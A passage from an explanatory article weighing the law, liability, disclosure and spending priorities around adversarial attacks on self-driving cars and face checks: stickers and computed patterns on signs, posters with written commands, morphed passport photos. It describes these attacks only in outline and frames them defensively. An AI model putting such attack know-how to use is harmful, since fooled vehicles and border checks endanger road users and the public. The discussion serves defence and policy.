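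Laws in California and Britain already cover people who alter traffic signs, whether the alteration misleads a human driver or a camera. California's Vehicle Code prohibits attaching material to an official traffic sign. It also prohibits unofficial signs that imitate official ones or are meant to direct traffic, which would cover many appearing attacks and posters with written commands. In Britain, interfering with traffic equipment is a serious offence if a reasonable person would see that it was dangerous.

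Interfering with the car instead of the sign can be harder to prosecute. In the Denver case, the district attorney's office first said no crime had been committed because there was no damage. It later began collecting evidence of damage, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism after four incidents involving Waymos.

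Someone injured in a crash may also seek compensation from the car's maker. New EU liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts consider a product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it was defective. If a defect and a vandal's sticker together cause the damage, the vandal's role doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. The victim still has to show that the car was defective, which will be difficult if no standard specifies which stickers a car should withstand.

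Researchers who find a flaw can tell the maker before they publish, as Wang and colleagues did with the four manufacturers in the roof study. The maker can then correct the model before anyone copies the attack. Publishing a finished pattern lets defenders train their models on it, but attackers can also print it. The balance is different for passports, because a software update can't fix a morphed photograph in a passport that is already in circulation.

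### Which problems deserve the money first

Driverless cars have caused plenty of trouble without being attacked. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* lists Waymo's problems in 2026, including the flooded road and a pause in motorway rides while it improved how its cars handle construction zones. About a dozen cars also got stuck in traffic after the July 4 fireworks, some until their batteries ran out. A CNN investigation found reports of cars running red lights and coming too close to pedestrians.

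These failures happen in ordinary use, whereas nobody has confirmed a crash caused by a computed pattern, so money spent on fixing them is more likely to prevent an injury soon than money spent on defending against such patterns. Some of the fixes would also help against attackers, since a car that can cope with a missing or dirty stop sign depends less on reading every sign correctly.

The argument for stricter testing is that attackers choose their conditions deliberately. A car may drive millions of miles without meeting a particular pattern, then fail every time it passes one. C2, the car that missed a stop sign in the roof tests, read clean signs correctly on every pass, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. A maker that waited for the first confirmed attack would also have to fix the problem while people were already copying the attack.

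Rafay Baloch, who founded the security firm RedSec Labs, told Ismail that posters with written commands were "a wake-up call, not a crisis". His view is also reasonable for attacks on cars in general. Most of the money should go toward preventing ordinary failures, but adding altered signs to the tests that carmakers already run would cost little by comparison.

Borders are different because criminals already exploit gaps in the checks there and have customers for this service. Passport offices that still accept photographs supplied by applicants should stop before anyone spends much on detecting patterned glasses. Airports that let passengers board without comparing their faces with their documents can close that gap even more easily by having staff check passports.
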